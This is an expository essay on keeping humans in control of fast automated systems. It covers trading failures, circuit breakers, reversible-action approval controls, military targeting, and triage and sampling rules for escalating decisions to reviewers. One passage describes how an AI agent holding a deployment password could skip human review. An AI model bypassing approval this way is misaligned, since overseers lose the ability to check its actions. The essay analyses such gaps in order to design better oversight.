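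The cause of a crash matters less for escalation than its duration, because nobody can review a half-second crash while it is happening. Many of the prices did not fully recover, and any sales at the bottom went through before a person could respond. People can only set rules before such a crash or cancel trades after it.

### Knight Capital

When automated trading brought down the American broker Knight Capital, its staff had more time to respond than one might infer from the numbers. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. In July 2012 Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. On that server, a signal meant for the new software activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old function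 no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders.

After the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,480 a second. (In its press release, the SEC (2013) gives over 4 million as the number of orders, not trades.) Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, an average of $10 million a minute.

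Knight's staff needed to notice one fault and disconnect one system, not review 1,480 trades a second, which no person could have done. They had almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight's computers detected the error and, from 8:01 that morning, sent staff 97 emails that named it. The emails failed to alert staff because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

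After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up but could not work out why. The main monitoring screen did not show each account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which spread the fault to those servers too. Knight had a way to stop the system but lacked the information that it was time to use it, which Wiener called the other half of control. Knight also had no written procedure for when to disconnect.

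An automatic stop would have helped far more than a faster employee. The account where the unwanted positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped trading after about a second. Staff could then have spent the rest of the morning diagnosing the problem. Knight already had an automatic shutdown like this for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

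### A five-second pause

An automatic stop worked during the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. It paused trading in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, on a market run by the Chicago exchange operator CME. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), which CME's executive chairman gave to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later, describes the events. At 1:45:28 p.m. Chicago time, the E-mini had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, and the next automatic sales would have pushed the price past a preset threshold. The system therefore stopped matching orders for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel most kinds of order. Trading resumed slightly above the last price, and the E-mini rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

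This sequence doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and Duffy, who ran the exchange, had an interest in crediting it. But *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW, reports that regulators also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew after the pause. Some individual stocks, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes after the E-mini began to recover. This is one episode, but the evidence suggests that the pause helped.

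CME's system stopped and restarted trading automatically, using a threshold and a five-second pause that people had chosen beforehand. Five seconds is long enough for a trader to enter a new order, but hardly long enough to find out why a market is falling. The pause probably worked because it let buy orders accumulate, and many of those may have come from other machines. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a big news event.

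The SEC chose a much longer pause for individual stocks. Under a rule it approved in June 2010, all American exchanges had to halt a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). That gives people time to read the news and reconsider their orders. But a drop of 0.8% in half a second would not trigger a halt, so most crashes of the kind Johnson and colleagues counted would probably pass without one.

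### Ways of buying time

Designers can make room for a person in several ways. They differ in what the person still decides, and when.

| Method | What a person decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at a preset limit | The limit, and whether to resume | Before the system runs, and during a pause if it is long enough |
| Hold an action | Whether this action goes ahead | Before it takes effect |
| Make actions reversible or staged | Whether to undo or extend an action | After it starts, while undoing it is still possible |
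| Use a safe default | What the system does while it waits, then the case itself | In advance, then whenever the person is ready |
| Slow the system down | How fast it may run, then individual cases | In advance, then as cases arise |

A preset limit works only if it measures the right quantity. Knight had a price control that blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best market price. It did not help on August 1 because it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had. Even for later orders, it would not have caught smaller price movements. A limit on Knight's total exposure would have caught the fault even if no one had foreseen its cause.

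Holding an action for review comes closest to ordinary escalation, because a person decides the individual case before anything happens. An approval button alone isn't enough to enforce the hold. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes a change to a program, which a person reviews somewhere else. If the agent holds the password that puts the change into effect, it can go ahead without waiting for the review. The paper proposes storing each approval as a record tied to the evidence behind it, and checking that record against the action when the action runs.

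Designers can also save time by holding only the last irreversible step for human review. The pharmacy could pack the antidote while the pharmacist examines the case, and wait for approval only before handing it over. The two jobs then take about ten minutes instead of 16, so a patient who needs the antidote within 12 minutes gets it in time. If the pharmacist refuses, the packing is wasted.

If an action is reversible, a human can still respond after the system acts, until the action can no longer be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formally defines an action *a* as reversible if another action *a*⁻¹ returns the world to its earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) sets a stricter test for software agents, requiring that the agent's own software be able to restore the earlier state without outside help. A database change with a saved earlier version passes this test, but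 sending an email or deleting a file from a storage service that the software does not control fails.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a control that decides whether an action needs approval based on how reversible it is. They sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five levels of reversibility and ran the control on recordings of agents at work. In all 29 runs where they could trace an attack to an action, the control held that action for approval. A simpler rule, which distinguished only between reading and changing data, did so in 18. The reversibility control added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, so a person could protect against irreversible mistakes without constant interruption.

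These results depend on labels that people may not agree on. When a reviewer with AI assistance rated 148 of the tools, only 75 ratings matched the researchers'. The researchers' experiments with files, databases and browsers also showed that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found some way to roll back an agent's actions in only 27. Methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

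Staging limits damage by applying an action on a small scale first. It gives people useful time to respond only if a stage can reveal the problem and somebody checks for it. Knight installed its software on a few servers at a time over several days, but this did not protect the firm, because the orders that would expose the fault did not arrive until August 1 and nobody checked whether each installation was complete.

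*Builder, Defender, Breaker* combines several of these methods for cases where a person cannot approve each action in time, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", the set of actions the machine may take by itself. Every action in it must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate, and people audit these actions afterwards. The machine may not take any other action without approval, even when there is no time to get it. This rule is sound when a wrong action is worse than doing nothing, but a computer may leak its most valuable data while a remedy waits for approval.

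Slowing the system gives people more time to respond. A car 200 meters from an obstacle would reach it in about seven seconds at 100 km/h and about 14 at 50 km/h, so a car that brakes gently while it requests help gives its driver twice as long. Liang and colleagues describe this kind of slowing as a safety fallback, which also makes it a safe default in light traffic.

Some deliberate delays are far too short to give a person time to react. In 2016 a new American exchange sent its orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fiber, delaying them by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. A delay that allowed for a one-second human reaction would be almost 2,900 times as long. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, warns that nobody knew how even this small delay would affect the whole market. He examined one episode in which delayed price reports arrived in bunches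 and sharp price changes followed within milliseconds. He suggests that trading programs responded to each bunch as if it were a burst of activity. Slowing part of a system can therefore create new faults while it prevents others.

### When waiting does harm

All these methods are weaker when the system has a duty to act. The pharmacy breaches one of its two duties whether it holds an urgent medicine or dispenses it, and a swallowed dose can't be undone, so neither action is a safe default. A pharmacist can sometimes supply a small amount to last until the review is done, but this doesn't help if the first dose could be dangerous. If the patient needs the medicine within five minutes and the review takes six, somebody has to decide beforehand which duty takes priority.

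Stopping can also do harm where no duties conflict, as when stopped robotaxis blocked an ambulance in San Francisco. Even at Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of American stock trading, disconnecting the system would have held up customers' orders. Losing $10 million a minute was clearly worse, but staff saw the harm in stopping before they understood the harm in carrying on. A written rule on when to disconnect would have spared them from weighing the two under pressure.

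Slowing down can cause a different problem when rivals keep going. During the 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 1:46:10 p.m. Chicago time, under its own rule for stocks whose prices were moving sharply. Orders could still go to other exchanges, which did not slow down and had fewer buyers. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares traded for one cent. Duffy blames this rerouting, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators also suspected that slowing trading on only one exchange had made matters worse.

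Rerouting can't explain all of Duffy's examples. Procter & Gamble also hit its low after the New York exchange slowed trading in it, but by Duffy's own times, 3M hit its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in that stock. The Accenture case is still strong enough to show the danger. The SEC's later halts applied to every American exchange at once, which removed the incentive to trade elsewhere.

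Uniform rules of this kind need an authority over all the competitors. Without one, whoever slows down is at a disadvantage. Johnson and colleagues describe a new transatlantic cable meant to save traders five milliseconds. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can also undermine the main attraction of AI agents, their autonomy. A company that adds a one-minute pause for human review may be safer but still lose its customers to one that doesn't.

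### Military time pressure

Armed forces face the same problem without a common regulator. The shortest deadlines are in defense against incoming rockets and missiles. An operator has half a second to override the C-RAM gun system, which is about twice as long as a simple reaction takes but less than the average time people take to choose between four buttons. An operator who is already suspicious could press a switch in time, but nobody could first examine the radar data and consider whether the object might be a friendly aircraft.

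There is no safe default here either, because holding fire lets a real rocket land. People have to exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where to place the system, when to switch it on and which objects it may shoot at. Commanders can revise those choices as conditions change, for example by switching the system to manual when friendly aircraft are due. These limits resemble an action envelope, except that the actions inside it are irreversible.

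Choosing targets for an attack is different because the attacker often sets the deadline. A building, for example, will usually still be there in an hour. Yet armed forces are trying to speed this up too. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such effort. The scale is also growing. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of the people using Maven, the American military's AI system for analyzing battlefield data and identifying targets.

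Fast suggestions need not mean hasty decisions. If software prepares in seconds what used to take analysts an hour, a commander could spend the hour on checking the result. But a force that expects its enemy to move quickly will be tempted to use the saved time to strike sooner. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its goals, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

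Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified to a human rights commission of the US Congress in September 2026 that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation and intervene before it causes harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She added that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists nearly the same requirements for effective review and concludes that approval becomes largely formal without them.

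A few minutes may be enough to review a simple target but far too little when the reviewer must check who lives in a building. The public rules don't settle how much time is enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that wording does not specify how long a reviewer should have or what they should check.

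In November 2026 the American and Chinese governments both endorsed human involvement, in equally general terms. The day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

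Bessent also put the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If the agreement requires a human to take part in every military decision, a gun that fires at rockets within half a second either breaks it or complies only because someone switched the gun on earlier. If the agreement covers only the launch of major operations, the gun is probably exempt. So are the many smaller decisions made once an operation is under way, which an AI system could make at any speed.

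## Choosing which cases a person should see

When reviewers have time for only some of a system's cases, they should see the ones where their attention prevents the most harm. Triage means choosing those cases before the system acts, according to expected harm or difficulty. The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. Applied to escalation, the rule is:

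escalate if chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review

If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, the system should escalate every case where it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The same rule works for harm instead of money, as long as errors and reviews are measured on the same scale.

Researchers usually set the cost of an error at 1 and write c for the cost of review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and sends everything in between to a person. It doesn't need an exact probability, because 88% and 96% both lead to yes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from case to case, so a pharmacy could set a higher c for cases that need a specialist.

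If the probabilities are exact, no rule gives a better tradeoff between errors and reviews than Chow's. Chow showed that one could then calculate the error rate without checking any answers, from how the share of rejected items changes with the threshold. But nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and the costs are usually unknown too, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of item. For example, a pharmacy whose software is overconfident about blood thinners could use a stricter threshold for them.

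### A threshold that depends on the backlog

Chow's rule treats the cost of review as fixed, although a case that joins a long queue delays other cases. Saketos and colleagues replace the fixed cost with one that rises with the backlog. Their rule is:

escalate if c_e × (1 − h_j) > M_t(b)

Here c_e is the cost of a wrong answer, and j is the system's confidence level, which in their experiments depends on how many of a language model's 20 attempts at a question gave the same answer. The share of answers at that level that are correct is h_j, so the chance of error is 1 − h_j. M_t(b) is the marginal cost of escalating a case at time t when b cases are already waiting. It is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs from the longer queue.

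Suppose an error means a loss of 100 units, and escalating a case means a loss of 5 when the queue is empty and 20 when it is long. If the machine decides a case with a 10% chance of error, the expected loss is 10. That is more than the loss from escalating when the queue is empty, so a person sees the case. It is less than the loss from escalating when the queue is long, so the machine decides alone. The accuracy below which the system escalates, 1 − M_t(b)/c_e, falls from 95% with an empty queue to 80% with a long one.

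The queue in this model also has a maximum length. When it is full, the system cannot escalate anything, so it accepts the machine's answer even if that answer is probably wrong. That may be tolerable for a service that answers trivia questions, but a pharmacy would need to keep some places free for its riskiest cases, or hold those cases until a place opens.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a similar rule for social media. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds, which send reviewers too many posts in busy periods and leave them idle in quiet ones, while the machine makes mistakes they could have prevented. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, a post joins the review queue if the expected harm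 of leaving it to the machine, over the time the post would stay relevant, outweighs the congestion it adds. They estimate congestion by counting the similar posts already waiting.

Their model also shows why the most uncertain cases are not always the best ones to review. One type of post might be equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good. Whether the machine keeps or removes such a post, its expected loss is half a unit. A second type might do one unit of good 95% of the time and 15 units of harm the other 5%. The machine keeps these posts up because they do more good than harm on average, and it is right 19 times out of 20. But its expected loss is 0.75 units per post, so a reviewer's time is better spent on the second type.

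### Treating like cases differently

If the threshold for human review depends on the backlog, requests from two patients with the same prescription and the same 10% risk can be handled differently because one asked at 3 p.m. and the other at 9 a.m. This looks unfair, since the queue has nothing to do with either patient's medical needs.

The best defense is that a fixed threshold doesn't treat the two patients alike either. If the pharmacy escalates both cases, the afternoon patient and those further back in the queue wait much longer and may get their medicine too late. In the example, escalating the afternoon case would prevent 10 units of expected harm and cause 20, mostly to other people. A rule against escalating that case can still give every patient's harm the same weight.

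This defense works only if the 20 units measure harm to people who are waiting. If they include overtime pay, the afternoon patient is taking a risk to save the company money. A backlog also depends partly on how many pharmacists the company hires, and if it hires too few, its own formula would justify less review. Two safeguards would help. The pharmacy could set a level of risk above which a person always sees the case, whatever the queue. It could also record every case that it would have escalated in a quiet hour but didn't. With the thresholds above, these are the cases with a 5% to 20% chance of error that arrived when staff were busy. If the list grew, that would be evidence that the pharmacy needs more staff.

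### Learning only from the cases people see

So far, the system's error rate at each confidence level has been taken as known. In practice, the system has to estimate it from reviewers' answers, which it gets only for the cases it escalates. This is called selective feedback.

Software that chooses which cases to escalate can remain overconfident indefinitely. Suppose the pharmacy's software is 98% confident in its decisions on a certain kind of case but is right only 85% of the time. The expected cost of an error seems to be 2 units, less than the 5 that a review costs, so the software escalates none of these cases. No pharmacist sees them, so nothing corrects its confidence. Underconfidence, by contrast, tends to correct itself. If the software were 85% confident but right 98% of the time, it would escalate these cases, and the pharmacists' answers would soon show that it was too cautious.

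Saketos and colleagues simulated a "greedy" system that treated its accuracy so far at each confidence level as its true accuracy. A few lucky answers early on could make it permanently stop escalating at that level. They measured the system's extra loss compared with an ideal policy that knew the true accuracies from the start, counting each wrong answer as 1 unit. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, the extra loss ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that escalated least usually had the highest losses.

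Their remedy is to make the system assume the worst about itself until reviewers' answers show otherwise. With no reviews, it assumes that it is never right. After N reviews at a given confidence level, of which a share ĥ found the machine correct, it uses the lowest accuracy q that is still reasonably compatible with the results. This is the smallest q for which:

N × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T

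T is the total number of rounds, and kl, the relative entropy, measures how badly a true accuracy of q would fit an observed accuracy of ĥ. Over 100,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 14. If reviewers have checked 20 answers and all were correct, the system assumes an accuracy of only 50%. If they have checked 100 and all were correct, it assumes 87%. To reach the quiet-hour threshold of 95% and decide such cases alone, it would need about 270 correct answers in a row.

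In the main experiments, small Qwen language models answered 100,000 questions from two mathematics datasets and a set of medical multiple-choice questions. On the medical questions, the pessimistic method had an extra cost of 100 with one of the models, compared with 2,237 for the greedy system and 2,579 for a system that took the model's agreement with itself at face value. A system that learned cautiously but ignored the queue did worst, at 7,610, because it kept adding cases to a backlog that the experts couldn't clear.

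The pessimistic method isn't always better. On one mathematics dataset, where a model's confidence happened to match its accuracy closely, taking that confidence at face value resulted in a cost of 102, compared with 298 for the pessimistic method and 115 for a less cautious version of it. But an operator can't know that the confidence is accurate without having people check it.

The "experts" in these experiments were answer keys, not people, and a random process determined when they were free. The model also assumes that the costs are known, that cases arrive independently and that the system's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. The last assumption matters most for a service that runs for years. Once reviews have shown that the system is accurate enough at some confidence level, it may stop escalating cases at that level. If new drugs later make it less accurate, selective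 feedback hides the decline. Random checks of cases that it didn't escalate would supply the missing answers.

Lykouris and Weng's method can also send a post to the front of the queue because the reviewer's answer would improve later decisions, even if the post itself isn't worth a review. To protect reviewers' time, it allows only one such post in the queue at a time. Training the rule for choosing an expert can also take a lot of expert time. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) cut expert queries in training to below 40% of the usual number without losing accuracy, though they worked with examples whose right answers were already known.

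### When the reviewer can be wrong

Lykouris and Weng, like Saketos and colleagues, assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers make mistakes too, a review prevents only the errors that the machine would make and the reviewer would not. The rule then becomes:

escalate if cost of an error × (machine's error rate − reviewer's error rate) > cost of review

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 units and a review as a loss of 5. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time and the pharmacist 2%, a review prevents an expected loss of 8 units, so the system should escalate the case. If the pharmacist is tired and wrong 6% of the time, a review prevents an expected loss of only 4 units, and the system should no longer escalate it.

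Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when people can handle only a fixed share of the work, the best policy gives them the cases where their advantage over the machine is largest. These are often not the cases that are hardest for the machine. Suppose the machine is right 55% of the time on one kind of case and a pharmacist 60%, while on another kind the machine is right 85% of the time and the pharmacist 99%. The machine is less accurate on the first kind, but the pharmacist improves accuracy by 14 percentage points on the second and only 5 on the first. Formally, each case x goes to the agent a with the highest μ_a(x) − λ_a, where μ_a(x) is the agent's expected accuracy on that case and λ_a is a "shadow price" for the agent's time. An agent's shadow price rises when too many cases would otherwise go to that agent.

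Reviewers' accuracy also changes during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to escalate by considering both the case and how many cases the reviewer has already handled. The simulated reviewer improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve as they review more cases. The researchers compared the system with four methods that assume constant human accuracy, and averaged the results over every possible division of work between human and machine. On a standard set of images, with normal fatigue, the system was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the best of the other methods. When reviewers stayed fresh, its lead shrank to about 2.5 percentage points.

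There is some evidence for the simulated decline. In an earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite, the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients after a mammogram fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. When Zhang's team gave their simulated reviewers this decline, their method still did best. But they did not test it with real reviewers, and they assumed that every case is equally tiring, which is unlikely when some take a minute and others half an hour.

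Fatigue-aware triage also treats the reviewer's workload as fixed. Late in a shift, it leaves difficult cases to the machine because the pharmacist has become less reliable. The pharmacy could instead shorten the shift or bring in a second pharmacist. As with the backlog, a formula that adapts to poor working conditions can make it easier for an employer to leave them unchanged.

### How many errors triage finds

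*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured how well triage can find errors in a realistic task. The system reads reports of prostate cancer trials and fills in a table of 133 entries for each report. Two AI agents extract every entry separately. One gets the whole document and the other has to search for the relevant pages. If the agents disagree, or if a further automated check can't confirm the value, the entry joins a queue for human review.

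The queue contained 15.6% of the entries and 40% of the errors. Correcting every error in it would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of entries at random would raise it only to 93.0%, so disagreement was a useful signal. But reviewers who saw only the queue would have missed the other 60% of the errors. About 27% of queued entries were wrong, and the figures imply that about one in 13 of the others was also at least partly wrong.

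The agents probably missed so many errors because both run on the same language model. They read the documents in different ways, but if they misread a table in the same way, they give the same wrong value. The gains from reviewing more entries also shrank quickly. Also reviewing the entries that both agents had left empty raised accuracy to 98.0%, but reviewers would have had to check 63.4% of the table. These results are an upper limit because Ahuja and colleagues assumed that reviewers correct every error they see.

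A 60% miss rate would alarm a pharmacy, and the obvious response is to require proof that unreviewed cases are safe enough. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for a small AI model that diagnoses patients. After the model makes a diagnosis, the system hides the diagnosis and reasoning, then has the same model rate on a five-level scale whether the medical evidence alone is sufficient. The highest-scoring half of cases are candidates for acceptance without review.

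Before using the system, a hospital tries it on local cases with known diagnoses. It then calculates the Wilson lower bound, an estimate of the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct, set low to allow for luck in a small sample. The hospital may accept diagnoses automatically only if this bound is at least 95%. If the system accepts 150 of 300 trial cases, it passes with three wrong diagnoses among those 150 and fails with four. If it fails, the hospital tries a version that repeats each consultation five times and looks for agreement. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

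On 551 acute cases, the model was right 84.0% of the time overall and 98.9% of the time in the accepted half. The other half contained 96.6% of the wrong diagnoses. This is much more than the 40% the EviSearch queue caught, but clinicians would have to review half of all cases instead of about a sixth.

The method did less well when information was missing. When Qiu and colleagues removed the imaging results from the records of 181 liver cancer patients, the share of correct diagnoses in the accepted half fell from 98.9% to 84.6%. Repeating the consultation didn't help, because the model often made the same mistake all five times. The test worked as intended here, sending all cases to clinicians in nearly every trial. But a hospital uses triage because its clinicians can't review every case, so sending them all is safe only if enough clinicians are available.

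A system can also meet a bound on the average while doing badly for one group of patients. With complete records, every accepted liver case was the more common of two cancers. When the researchers added more patients with the rarer cancer, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 88.3%.

At high volume, a 95% target is far too low. If the pharmacy decided 999,000 requests a day without review and 5% of the decisions were wrong, it would make about 50,000 errors a day. A 99.99% target would allow about 100 errors a day. To prove that it met this target, using the same formula, the pharmacy would need roughly 27,000 accepted test cases without a single error. Mass services may have that many test cases, but a hospital department usually doesn't.

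### Uncertainty about facts and moral difficulty

All of these methods look for cases where there is a right answer and the machine may miss it. In a norm conflict, the facts can be clear while the duties still conflict. Suppose the pharmacy's software has conclusive records that a patient needs a medicine today and that nobody has yet ruled out a dangerous interaction. A rule that escalates cases based on uncertainty would leave this decision to the software. The same rule would escalate an illegible prescription, which creates a great deal of uncertainty but no moral difficulty.

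The pharmacy could instead escalate every norm conflict, however confident the model is. Software can often detect such a conflict without knowing which duty should prevail. This would work well for the explicit duties in the example, but less well for a duty such as taking reasonable care, because deciding whether that duty applies already takes judgment. It would also escalate all 1,000 daily conflicts without showing which matter most.

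A system can also be confident and wrong about values. Even on factual questions, agreement among a model's answers is weak evidence that they are right. On the medical questions that Saketos and colleagues used, two small models were correct only 79% and 68% of the time when all 20 of their attempts at a question agreed. Those mistakes could be identified with an answer key, but there is no answer key for whether an urgent need outweighs an unresolved risk. A model that has absorbed a bad priority in training will probably apply it every time, so there would be no disagreement to trigger a review.

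One could instead train the system on experienced pharmacists' rulings to predict how they would decide each case. If it predicts that they would disagree, the case is probably hard. Predicted disagreement is a better signal than the model's confidence, and the pharmacy can check it by showing the same cases to several pharmacists. It still misses cases in which the pharmacists agree but patients would object.

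The human-advantage rule also has a problem when pharmacists disagree. Suppose ten pharmacists would split six to four on a case. A single pharmacist would then match the majority only 60% of the time. If the machine does as well, the pharmacist has no advantage in accuracy, and the rule leaves the most divisive cases to the machine. More rulings would not help, because the disagreement does not come from missing data. If a person should decide such a case, the reason is that someone must have the authority to choose and be answerable for the choice. A pharmacy that accepts this reason should require escalation for divisive cases, since the rule's formula does not account for authority.

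The last objection is that whoever sets the losses has already made the moral choice. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the interaction is dangerous, and wrongly dispensing the medicine is assigned a loss of 1,000 units. Dispensing then has an expected loss of 20. The expected loss from withholding depends on how bad it is to refuse a patient who could safely have taken the medicine. The machine chooses the action with the lower expected loss, but escalates if even that is above the loss assigned to review, which is 15 here.

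| Cost of wrongly withholding | Expected cost of withholding | Machine's preferred action | Does a person see the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | Dispense (expected cost 20) | Yes, because 20 is more than 15 |
| 10 | 9.8 | Withhold (expected cost 9.8) | No, because 9.8 is less than 15 |

The medical facts are the same in both rows. An engineer who entered 10 instead of 50 would reverse the priority between the two duties and keep pharmacists from seeing the case. The penalty for delay has a similar effect. In one of Saketos and colleagues' simulations, raising the penalty for keeping a case waiting from 0.005 to 0.5 per round cut the escalation rate from 50% to 23%, and the share of correct answers fell from 91% to 81%.

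The best reply is that any way of rationing attention involves a choice like this. Taking cases in order of arrival, for example, treats a rash and a possible overdose as equally urgent. If the pharmacy writes down how it weighs different harms, pharmacists, patients and regulators can at least see and dispute those weights, which they can't do with an engineer's unstated judgment. This reply is convincing only if the pharmacy publishes the weights and lets someone other than the engineer set them.

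Disagreement about the harms can also show which cases need a person. Suppose the people consulted rate the harm of wrongly withholding the medicine anywhere from 10 to 50. At every rating in that range, dispensing does less expected harm if the chance of a dangerous interaction is below about 1%, and withholding does less if the chance is above about 5%. Between 1% and 5%, the answer depends on whose rating the machine uses, so those are the cases to escalate. Someone still has to choose whom to consult, and some people will deny that a patient's right to treatment can be weighed on such a scale. The method also saves time only if most conflicts fall outside the disputed range. If 900 of the pharmacy's 1,000 daily conflicts fall inside it, pharmacists still have 90 hours of cases to examine every day.

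## Checking a sample of decisions afterwards

Even good triage leaves most decisions without a human check. In sampling, people check a selected share of completed decisions to find errors in the system. It works even for decisions that a machine makes in milliseconds, because a reviewer can examine the record a day later.

In the simplest kind of sampling, every decision has the same chance of selection. If the pharmacy checks 1,000 of a day's decisions at random and finds 50 errors, the best estimate is that 5% of all that day's decisions were wrong. The usual formula for the uncertainty is:

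margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of errors and n the number of decisions checked. About 95% of samples give a result within this margin of the true share. In the example the margin is 1.35 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula. An exact version includes a correction for it, but this matters only when people check a large part of the total:

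| Decisions made | Decisions checked | Margin of error if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.28 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.35 points |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 1.35 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.67 points |

The pharmacy could therefore grow a hundredfold and still measure its error rate equally well with the same number of checkers. At six minutes each, 1,000 checks take 100 hours, as much time as all of the pharmacy's escalated cases. Unlike the escalated cases, the checks don't have to increase as the service grows.

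### Finding common errors

Checking a small sample can reveal a common fault. Since 2020, software at the US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) has granted some death benefits to survivors without human involvement. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, examined 160 of about 8,100 such grants from one year. The evidence supported most of the grants, but all 160 failed to list that evidence as the law requires. An analyst had reported this in April 2020, and VBA closed the report the same month without fixing the fault.

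VBA's own reviews of automated decisions did not always catch such faults. The checklist mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. It left out much of what the law requires in the letters. VBA replied that checklists for human work are meant to find variation between people, which rule-based software does not have. That justifies checking fewer cases under each rule, but not leaving a legal requirement off the checklist. VBA has since revised the checklist, and VA OIG accepted the revision in July 2026.

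Sampling finds common human errors equally well. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated from a sample that staff made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases about reducing a veteran's compensation. The two audits covered different work and different errors, so they don't show whether people or software did better.

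A fault in a fixed rule is easy to find because it recurs in every case the rule covers. But the Department of Veterans Affairs is exploring generative AI for preliminary decisions on disability claims. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026), testimony from Congress's audit office, warns that errors in such systems could be harder to detect because even their designers may not fully understand how the systems produce their results.

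### Why sampling misses rare errors

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of decisions contain an error, checking 1,000 decisions will almost certainly find at least one error. The chance of finding none is about one in 23,000.

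Now suppose that 10 of the pharmacy's 1,000,000 daily decisions are seriously harmful. Checking 1,000 decisions a day gives the pharmacy a 1% chance each day of finding one. On average, it finds one every 100 days, and in that time it makes 1,000 harmful decisions. There is a 37% chance that it finds none in 100 days. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to keep checking for about 300 days.

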